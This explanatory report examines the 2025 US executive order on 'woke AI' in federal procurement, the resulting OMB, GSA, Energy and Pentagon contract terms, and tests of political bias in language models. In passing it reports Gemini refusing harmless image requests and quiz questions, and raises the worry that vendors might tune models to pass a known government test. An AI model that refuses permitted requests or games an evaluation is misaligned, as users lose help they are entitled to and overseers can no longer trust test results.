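# The 2025 US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government"

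## What does the order require, and why was it issued?

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) whose developers have followed two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. LLMs are AI models that learn from large amounts of text and generate natural-language answers to prompts; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on them. "Woke" is a mostly pejorative word for progressive views on race, sex and gender. The body of the order uses the more official phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which commonly refers to programmes that employers and universities run to recruit and support under-represented groups.

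### Executive orders and the government as customer

A President uses executive orders to set policy, mostly by instructing officials. An order has the force of law only when it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the President, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide for the Congressional Research Service. A later President can usually revoke an order, and courts can set aside what agencies do to carry it out if those actions conflict with a statute or the Constitution.

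Congress gave the President broad power over federal purchasing in a 1949 statute, which lets him set whatever policies he considers necessary for "economy" or "efficiency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*. Presidents of both parties have used it to write social policy into contracts, including bans on discrimination and rules on sick leave and minimum wages, according to Jordan Ascher's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). Some appeals courts read the statute more narrowly after President Biden required contractors' employees to take a COVID-19 vaccine, but Ascher, who favours the broad reading, writes that most appeals courts agree with it.

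The federal government has leverage over AI developers because it buys so much. In a March 2025 order, *Eliminating Waste and Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Consolidating Procurement* (White House, 2025), Trump put federal spending on common goods and services at about $490 billion a year. Single AI contracts are also large enough to matter to developers. Shortly before the July signing, Elon Musk's company xAI announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to the Associated Press report *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (The Star, 2025).

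### How developers shape a model's answers

A language model is first trained on raw text, much of it from the internet, and absorbs facts along with the biases of the people who wrote it. In post-training, people rate or write sample answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This stage strongly influences the model's tone, what it refuses and how it handles contested subjects. Finally, a developer, or a customer building on the model, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. Some developers also publish a model specification, which describes how they want their model to behave.

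Software can rewrite a request before it reaches the model. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* described ChatGPT adding gender and racial diversity to users' requests for pictures. The writer saw a legitimate reason for this, since the system often has no information about who is asking or what they expect to see, and a varied set of pictures is more likely to satisfy them.

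Trump's order mainly targets what developers deliberately add to their models. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, told the Associated Press that companies would find it extremely hard to comply, because models reflect all the contradictions and biases of human language. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also concluded that training makes it impossible to eliminate political bias entirely. The order contains rules about both developers' choices and results, and this objection has less force against the rules about choices.

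### Origins and the three incidents

In January 2025, Trump issued an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and giving his advisers 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The resulting AI Action Plan came out on the same day as Executive Order 14319. Rubin, Damle and colleagues note in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan is not formally binding. It recommended that the government contract only with LLM developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias" (text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), and the executive order made that recommendation an instruction.

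Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, designed the order. Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". He had been criticising "woke AI" for more than a year, according to Fortune (2025), and credited the conservative activist Chris Rufo with helping to define the term. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) made a more measured case, arguing that AI will shape how Americans learn and find information, so ideological bias in it can damage historical and scientific accuracy and erode public trust. A narrower and probably stronger argument is that a government buying a tool for facts and analysis may reasonably insist on one that puts accuracy first, whatever companies sell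 to everyone else.

Section 1 of *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) cites three incidents as evidence, without naming a company. All three match public reports about Google's Gemini from February 2024.

The best-known example is Gemini's image generator, which changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Google suspended the feature about three weeks after launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. Raghavan added that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Trump's order attributes the same pictures to training that put "DEI requirements" ahead of accuracy,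 and the investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, called the result "100% intentional".

Both sides agree that Google deliberately tuned for variety, but they disagree about whether it accepted false history as a consequence. Google's quick retreat does not settle this, since embarrassment would explain it either way. But Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) noted that Gemini had also drawn Nazis as women or people of colour, which is hard to see as the aim of any diversity policy. Its reporter concluded that Google had tried to reduce bias and done it badly.

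In the second incident, a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but complied for other races. The closest public source is Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*. Gemini gave Fox's testers such images for Black, Native American and Asian people, but for white people it replied that it was "hesitant". A Google product director, Jack Krawczyk, said that Gemini was "missing the mark", and Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted it to refuse pictures of any group. The order attributes this refusal to "another AI model", which may be loose drafting but could also mean a model other than Gemini. When Fox put the request to four chatbots for Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*, Microsoft's Copilot failed too, ChatGPT drew a picture with no people, and Meta AI complied.

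The third began with an X user who asked Gemini whether it was acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic athlete, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini's answer began with a no, then called the question "a complex one" with no easy answer, according to The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024). The order's drafters included only the no. Musk attacked the reply, but the Daily Dot found that his own chatbot, Grok, responded in the same way. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a general memo that some of Gemini's text and image answers had "shown bias". That June, three Republican senators, including future vice-president J.D. Vance, complained in a letter that Google had still made no public statement about the text answers (U.S. Senate, 2024).

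Two of the three incidents involve pictures, but the order's binding rule, in Section 3, covers only LLMs, which the order defines by their natural-language responses. Gemini's picture feature used a separate image model, Imagen 2, so the rule does not clearly cover the most famous incident. The order calls for later guidance to list factors for agencies to consider when deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of model.

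### The two principles and the disclosure route

Section 3 allows agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two principles. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, and must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model that answers an open question with false confidence breaches this rule, whatever its developer's motives.

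The ideological neutrality requirement applies to both models and developers. Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The words "such as" make DEI only an example, so a right-wing dogma would also count, at least on paper. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs. This ban does not seem to cover a slant that comes from the training text and that nobody at the company chose. It is unclear whether a developer who discovers such a slant and leaves it in place has acted intentionally.

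The ban on encoded judgments has an exception for those "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Under the first condition, the model may give a one-sided answer to an official who asks for the best case against a carbon tax. The "readily accessible" condition is more important. Under section 4, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, must let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, OMB must avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

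This makes the order partly a disclosure rule. A developer that instructs its model to favour gun control breaks the ban unless it publishes the instruction where users can readily find it. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, read the whole order this way. He told the Associated Press that it "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only requires companies to disclose how they steer a model.

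Chilson is right about the sentence on developers, but he doesn't address the others. Disclosure can satisfy only the neutrality principle, so publishing a system prompt does not excuse an untruthful answer. The sentence on manipulation also has no exception for disclosed judgments. Section 4 supports Chilson's reading by describing the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", but a strict agency could still rely on the sentence on manipulation. Secreto worried more about money than wording, because he expected companies to censor themselves to keep their contracts.

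### Two test cases

Under Section 1, DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation, discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The order does not define "ideological" or "neutral".

On the natural reading of the order, a chatbot complies if, when asked, it says that human activity is warming the climate and cites the scientific consensus, even in a year when one major party rejects it. The order's truth-seeking principle gives priority to scientific inquiry, and a party's dissent does not by itself make reliable information "contradictory". Reporting a well-supported finding is also not manipulation. The Action Plan also recommended deleting references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from a federal AI risk framework. This might worry a vendor, but it is weak evidence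 of how an agency would read the order, because it concerns a guidance document and not chatbot answers.

The question gets harder when the consensus involves a concept on the DEI list. Suppose the chatbot reports research on racial discrimination in hiring and uses the phrase "systemic racism" to explain it. Truth-seeking requires an accurate account of the research, but section 1 counts incorporating that concept as DEI. The better reading is probably that explaining evidence is not manipulation and that section 1, as a statement of purpose, adds no separate prohibition. But the wording allows other readings, and a vendor could avoid the risk by having the model give the findings without the phrase.

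A model's published specification might tell it to avoid demeaning language. Rufo said he had helped to identify DEI ideologies in the "operating constitutions" of AI systems, so one contributor to the order apparently had documents of this kind in mind. Some agencies would call the instruction ordinary courtesy, while others might call it ideological, especially if the developer extends it to pronouns. Under the order's sentence on developers, this disagreement hardly matters, because users can read the specification. The risk is in how the model applies the instruction. If it withholds an accurate statistic because the figure might demean someone, it fails the truth-seeking test even though the specification is public. If it refuses to write insults about one race but writes them about another, an agency could treat that as the discrimination that section 1 describes.

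### Limits

The order covers only federal procurement, so it places no obligations on companies that don't sell to federal agencies. Section 1 says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private marketplace. Section 4 required OMB's guidance to account for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription and give vendors latitude to comply in different ways. It also called for exceptions, "as appropriate", for national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems. OMB had 120 days to issue the guidance and did so in a memo on 11 December 2025, three weeks late.

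Every LLM contract that an agency signs after the guidance is issued must, as far as the law allows, require compliance with the principles. If the vendor falls short, does not fix the problem within a reasonable period and the agency ends the contract as a result, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service. Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable.

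Under Section 5, the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. A citizen who gets a slanted answer from a federal chatbot cannot sue under the order, and neither can a company that loses a sale to a more partisan rival. Vendors can still bring claims based on a statute or the Constitution. Otherwise, each agency, as the customer, judges whether a model is truthful and neutral enough to keep.

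## How has the order been written into federal contracts?

The order works through contract terms, and it left OMB to tell agencies what those terms should cover. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued that guidance in the December memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies then had to write their own clauses. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, published two drafts of its clause, and the final version has far less about ideology than the order does.

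### The OMB memo

Vought repeated the two principles almost word for word, but dropped "such as DEI" from the neutrality rule. He kept the exception for judgments that a user asks for or can readily see.

The memo covers any LLM that a federal department, independent agency or wholly owned government corporation buys, whatever the planned use. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Agencies don't have to apply the rules to models they get under a free open-source licence, though they should check those models against the principles before using them. The rules are weaker for image and voice generators, even though pictures made by Gemini helped to inspire the order. For these tools, agencies need only use the memo as a guide to what documents to request, "where practicable".

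Agencies must request four things from every LLM vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates proper from improper uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises things like training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox

Major developers already publish most of this, so the minimum costs them little. None of it has to include a test of political bias.

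An agency can ask for more information if it needs to, for example because the public will use the chatbot. It can request system prompts, particularly any instructions on handling contested or incomplete information, and ask what kinds of output the content filters block. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. Vendors may have to disclose any changes they made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, so a change made to satisfy a state AI law would count.

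Vought also told agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment. This helps an agency terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It also increases the vendor's financial risk, because under the False Claims Act a contractor that knowingly misstates something material to get paid can owe the government triple damages.

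Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report bad outputs. They should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

### What agencies had done by March

It is unclear how many agencies met the deadline. GSA had published a draft clause five days before it, but no final version. The Department of Energy issued its policy on 8 May, two months late. The Pentagon sent out contract templates in October.

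The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a ready-made clause saying that, by default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This is stricter than the order's rule on developers because it also covers unintentional slant.

Taken literally, the clause creates a problem for factual questions. A chatbot that attributes global warming to human activity, a topic energy officials are likely to ask about, disfavours the viewpoint that humans are not responsible. The clause also requires outputs to be factual and accurate. The sensible reading is that accuracy takes priority, but the text does not rank the two duties.

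Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If a contractor fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or terminate the contract. The clause doesn't mention the decommissioning costs that the order directs agencies to charge to vendors. It excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research. The department has promised separate guidance.

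### GSA's two drafts

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Most of it concerned data security and ownership, but one paragraph copied both principles from the order, including the language on DEI, and told contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow them.

The draft left out the exception for judgments that users request or can readily see. This was a large change because developers could no longer comply with the rule on encoded judgments by publishing those judgments.

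Another paragraph barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, concluded that the ban instead targeted system prompts, safety filters and restrictions on use, and traced it to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. The firm also saw a tension between the ban and the duty to be truthful. For example, a developer might tell its model to decline medical questions it cannot answer reliably. This would improve accuracy but could violate the ban. MeriTalk reported that civil-liberties advocates had warned that the draft could weaken the safeguards in commercial AI systems.

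GSA also reserved the right to test systems at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. It could suspend a system until the contractor fixed the problem. If it terminated a contract over the principles, the contractor owed reasonable decommissioning costs, with no upper limit.

In a second draft on 17 June, GSA removed the ban on refusals and the reference to DEI, and limited the clause to LLMs. But the rules on bias became stricter, as the Jenner & Block lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles rather than make "commercial efforts" to follow them, so a contractor could not excuse a violation by pointing to its AI supplier's usual practices.

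The June draft also listed ways a contractor might embed partisan judgments. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the passage, which covers the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), system prompts and other settings. The draft apparently still lacked the order's exception for disclosed judgments, and it mentioned system prompts only as a possible violation.

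The proposed clause would give contractors some protection. GSA's contracting officer would have to cap decommissioning costs in advance, and GSA would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### Objections to the June draft

GSA received more than 75 comments by August. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that nobody can guarantee accurate answers from an LLM because its outputs are probabilistic, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. It added that engineers cannot turn "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into reliable technical measures. It also saw a contradiction in telling contractors to reduce bias while apparently discouraging them from filtering outputs.

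The point about probability is a strong objection to a duty to "ensure" compliance, which a single bad answer could breach, but a much weaker objection to a duty to make an effort. The Alliance accepted this by proposing "commercially reasonable efforts" as the standard, although it warned that effort would not help contractors who could not tell what the principles meant.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller technology companies, went further and said that virtually every LLM would violate the June draft, because every developer deliberately selects training data. This overstates the problem, since the draft prohibited contractors from using data selection to embed partisan judgments, not from choosing data for quality or cost. The Association made a stronger argument about contractors who build on models that anyone can download. These contractors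 usually can't find out how the original developer chose its data, so they can't show that the developer had no political motive.

Both groups objected to secret tests. A contractor could spend heavily on neutrality and still lose its contract because an official understood the word differently, and the Association expected companies to raise their prices to cover this risk. It accepted one reason for secrecy, that companies might build models to pass a known test. It therefore proposed that the government describe the test in general terms when it signs the contract and not change the description afterwards. Vendors would then know what GSA meant by neutral without seeing the individual questions.

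Other companies objected that the draft put responsibility on the wrong party. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to these standards for models it does not control. Palantir also asked GSA to withdraw the clause and disputed the agency's authority to issue a government-wide rule. Nvidia, by contrast, worried that duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see government data. Microsoft was also concerned about open and third-party models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies that build LLMs into larger systems generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality.

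Republican senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd shared this concern. In a June letter that the Business Software Alliance cited, they complained that the clause made prime contractors liable for AI subcontractors, including ones with no direct government contract.

In a joint letter, civil-liberties and digital-rights groups named the "unbiased AI principles" as one of their main concerns. The groups were the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT).

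### The final clause

GSA released the final text of the clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its own purchasing regulation before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA still plans a formal rule, with another round of public comment.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of effort | "Commercial efforts" | Must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
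| Partisan judgments | Intentional encoding banned; DEI named as a dogma | Ban kept, with a list of methods; DEI not named | No ban |
| Government testing | Any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | Same, but GSA must disclose methods if it acts on the results | Right to test kept |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

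The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", according to the text Will quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The model must still acknowledge uncertainty. These terms keep a softer version of the truth-seeking principle, but little remains of the neutrality principle. GSA can still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

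Many of the changes match what commenters wanted. The "reasonable efforts" standard is close to the Business Software Alliance's proposal. Nvidia had argued that duties should follow the data, and subcontractors now have to comply only if they handle government data. The clause also no longer applies to AI that contractors use only internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But GSA kept the clause, which Palantir had asked it to withdraw, and its own tests, which the Alliance had asked it to give up. A GSA spokesperson said that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had used the feedback to clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable.

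Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when the principles nearly disappeared. She told Will, for *'Hallelujah'* (2026), that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually", but that the executive order limited what GSA could do. That limit matters for vendors because agencies that buy through GSA must still follow the OMB memo, which calls for contract terms on both principles. GSA's clause alone probably doesn't satisfy the memo, so a vendor could still face the stricter neutrality rule in an agency's own clause, such as the Department of Energy's.

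Critics now worry mainly about the government's discretion. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose content they disliked. For example, if a model asked for a short history of federal mortgage policy included a paragraph on racial discrimination in lending, officials would disagree about whether the paragraph was relevant history or unsolicited ideology. GSA's spokesperson did not address the phrase in the published remarks.

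CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought an administration with a political agenda could also stretch the words "accuracy" and "objectivity", but he considered the final version better balanced, with fewer openings for political abuse. That seems right about the contractor's duties, which are now lighter and clearer. But the government has more power to suspend a model, because suspension no longer depends on a performance problem that the contractor can fix.

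### The Pentagon's templates

On 20 October, John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent the military's buyers three templates: a form for choosing how much information to request from a vendor, standard wording for telling bidders which documents to submit, and language for the contract itself. Tenaglia said compliance with the White House's instructions was mandatory, but he let each part of the military adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

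This is compatible with the exemption for national security systems, which by law does not cover routine business software for tasks such as payroll and personnel management. A contract for a chatbot that helps staff draft personnel policies would normally need the new terms, while a contract for a model inside a targeting system would not. Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to exempt systems too, as far as practicable, and the Pentagon's buyers can use the templates to do this.

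The exemption covers some of the uses where a false answer could do the most damage. Vought's reason was that other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, already govern these systems. Political neutrality also matters less in a targeting system than in a chatbot that answers the public's questions, although accuracy matters at least as much.

### Self-assessment and enforcement

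Hickok (2026) criticised the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism describes the memo accurately. Vendors write the documents that every agency must request, and if an agency asks for bias test results, they come from tests designed and run by the vendor, which is unlikely to choose a test that its product fails.

It applies less well to the contract clauses that followed. GSA can run its own tests, and the Department of Energy requires validation before a system goes into use. But a right to test helps only if an agency has good tests and uses them. GSA has not had to publish its benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests are better than the vendors' own.

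Disclosing a system prompt has a different weakness, which is that training also shapes a model's answers, so two models with identical prompts can respond differently. An instruction to treat both parties fairly does not prove that the model does so, and Google's account of Gemini shows that results can differ from what a developer intended.

Disclosure still helps agencies enforce the order's rule on intentional judgments. An instruction to favour one party would be strong evidence of intent, and an agency could find it by reading a page of text. To check accuracy or detect unintended slant, the agency has to examine the model's answers.

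No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract because a model violated the principles. GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, but this came after the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, and not after a finding of political bias. Enforcement may be hard to see from outside, because an agency that dislikes a model's answers can choose another bidder or let a contract lapse without citing the principles, and a vendor can adjust its model before anyone complains. GSA's clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about how strictly agencies will apply it.

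## Are language models politically biased, and have they changed since the order?

Most tests find that leading language models lean left on American politics, but how far they lean depends heavily on the test. When The Washington Post tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June 2026, 80% of its answers gave only left-wing arguments. In an independent replication that allowed longer answers and dropped fringe questions, the figure was 16%. No published study appears to show that the order changed how any model answers.

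### Four meanings of bias

Anthropic, which publishes its own bias test, concedes that experts have settled neither what counts as political bias nor how to test for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Researchers have mostly measured four different things:

- stated opinions: which answers a model picks on a political quiz
- one-sided coverage: whether it gives only one side's arguments in reply to an open question
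- unequal treatment: whether it does better work for one side when people make matching requests, such as speeches for and against gun control
- perceived slant: whether readers think its answers favour a side

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a chatbot explains both sides of the rent control debate fairly but always recommends rent control. It might write equally good speeches for tenants and landlords, but it would score as left-leaning on a quiz. A chatbot that refused every political question would express no opinions and treat both sides alike, but it would be little use to an official who needed a policy summary.

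The order does not specify which of these counts as neutrality. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who studies how people perceive models' politics, complained in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias. The OMB memo gives paired prompts as an example, but these test only for unequal treatment.

### Political quizzes

In late 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly came out on the left. When Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues used a Danish test that matches voters with candidates, every model they tried landed at or to the left of the centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

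Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, but small changes in method can reverse the result. An early and widely reported finding that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats came from asking it to answer as itself and as an average supporter of each party. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that when a critic swapped the order in which the prompt mentioned the two parties, ChatGPT's own answers matched the Republican ones most of the time. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, also warned that asking models to play a persona may introduce artificial effects.

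Forced-choice questions also make political bias hard to measure. Gemini refused to answer Brookings' quizzes even when researchers pressed it repeatedly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes picked an option but described the choice as arbitrary. Grok scored further right on the Political Compass than in earlier testing, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built to be conservative, gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when Brookings repeated them.

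Few officials will ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a political slogan. Its answers to such questions in a quiz are some evidence of a tendency that might show up in other tasks, but they are little help in predicting how it would summarise a bill.

### The Washington Post test and its replication

In a test closer to ordinary use, the Post asked six models 30 political questions, told them to answer in no more than 30 words, and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in all its other answers.

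Each of the 30 answers is worth about three percentage points, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss this way.

Some of the questions were odd tests of balance. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. The scoring counts this as balance, but most Republicans would probably not recognise it as their position, so a model that argues only against wars of conquest is not obviously favouring the Democrats.

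The independent replication, whose author rejects the Trump administration's account of AI bias but published the code and data, shows how much the set-up mattered. It repeated the test on two of the models and removed the Post's conditions one after another:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeated with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38% |
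| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post also told models to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. The replication's author suspected that the word "essay" encouraged models to argue for one side, although the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

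For the last row, the author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Unlike the other steps, this one changes which answers count without changing the models' behaviour. It is still reasonable, since a question on which both parties mostly agree cannot reveal much about partisanship.

The Post's result has some value despite the word limit. A 30-word answer often has room for only one argument, so the test shows which side's argument a model leaves out when it cannot fit both, and GPT-5.5 nearly always left out the right's. Some people want short answers, and an agency might set a similar limit for a chatbot on its website. But the 80% figure does not describe GPT-5.5's answers without such a limit.

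An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so the replication also scored the answers more strictly. It found some preference for the left-leaning arguments in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. On a broader judgment of evidence, framing and conclusions, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were rated at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1% were rated even-handed and 15.8% centre-left.

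Two newer models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, did this scoring. Under the Post's original categories, the OpenAI model's labels matched 178 of the newspaper's 180. The stricter categories require more judgment, so their exact percentages are less reliable. Even so, the replication supports a more modest version of the Post's finding, that GPT-5.5 leans moderately left even when it covers both sides.

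### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version claims that the country "is being invaded" and asks why the government doesn't use the military.

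A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI scored its models' political bias from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored no higher than 0.138, and the two GPT-5 versions showed about 30% less bias. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

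OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could show bias.

A critic in NEPC's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* objected that slanting a question changes its meaning, so the two extremes may deserve different answers. This is a fair objection to comparing the content of the answers, but a weaker one to OpenAI's checks on tone, since a model can avoid belittling the user whatever the question. Brookings raised the more practical problem that OpenAI had given outsiders no way to reproduce the test.

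Anthropic published the prompts and method for its test of political even-handedness, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work from opposing political positions, and a Claude model grades whether the two responses are comparable in depth and quality. The test separately records refusals and whether the responses acknowledge opposing views. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, The Decoder reported.

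Newer Claude models still score high. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from requests for persuasion and for humorous stories with a political point. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the higher score did not come from declining more requests.

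Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.8, which the Post also tested, about as even-handed as Opus 4.7. This is compatible with the Post's figure of 43%, because Anthropic asks a model to help each side and compares the results, while the Post asked one question and counted which side's arguments appeared. A model that argues well for either party when asked may still tend to use the same party's arguments in a short answer.

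Both companies use models as graders because paying people to read thousands of answers for every release would be expensive. Different graders can apply different standards of equal treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded responses to 250 prompts. The largest gap between its grades and Claude's was for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one only noted that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. A vendor's score could therefore depend on which model an agency used as the grader.

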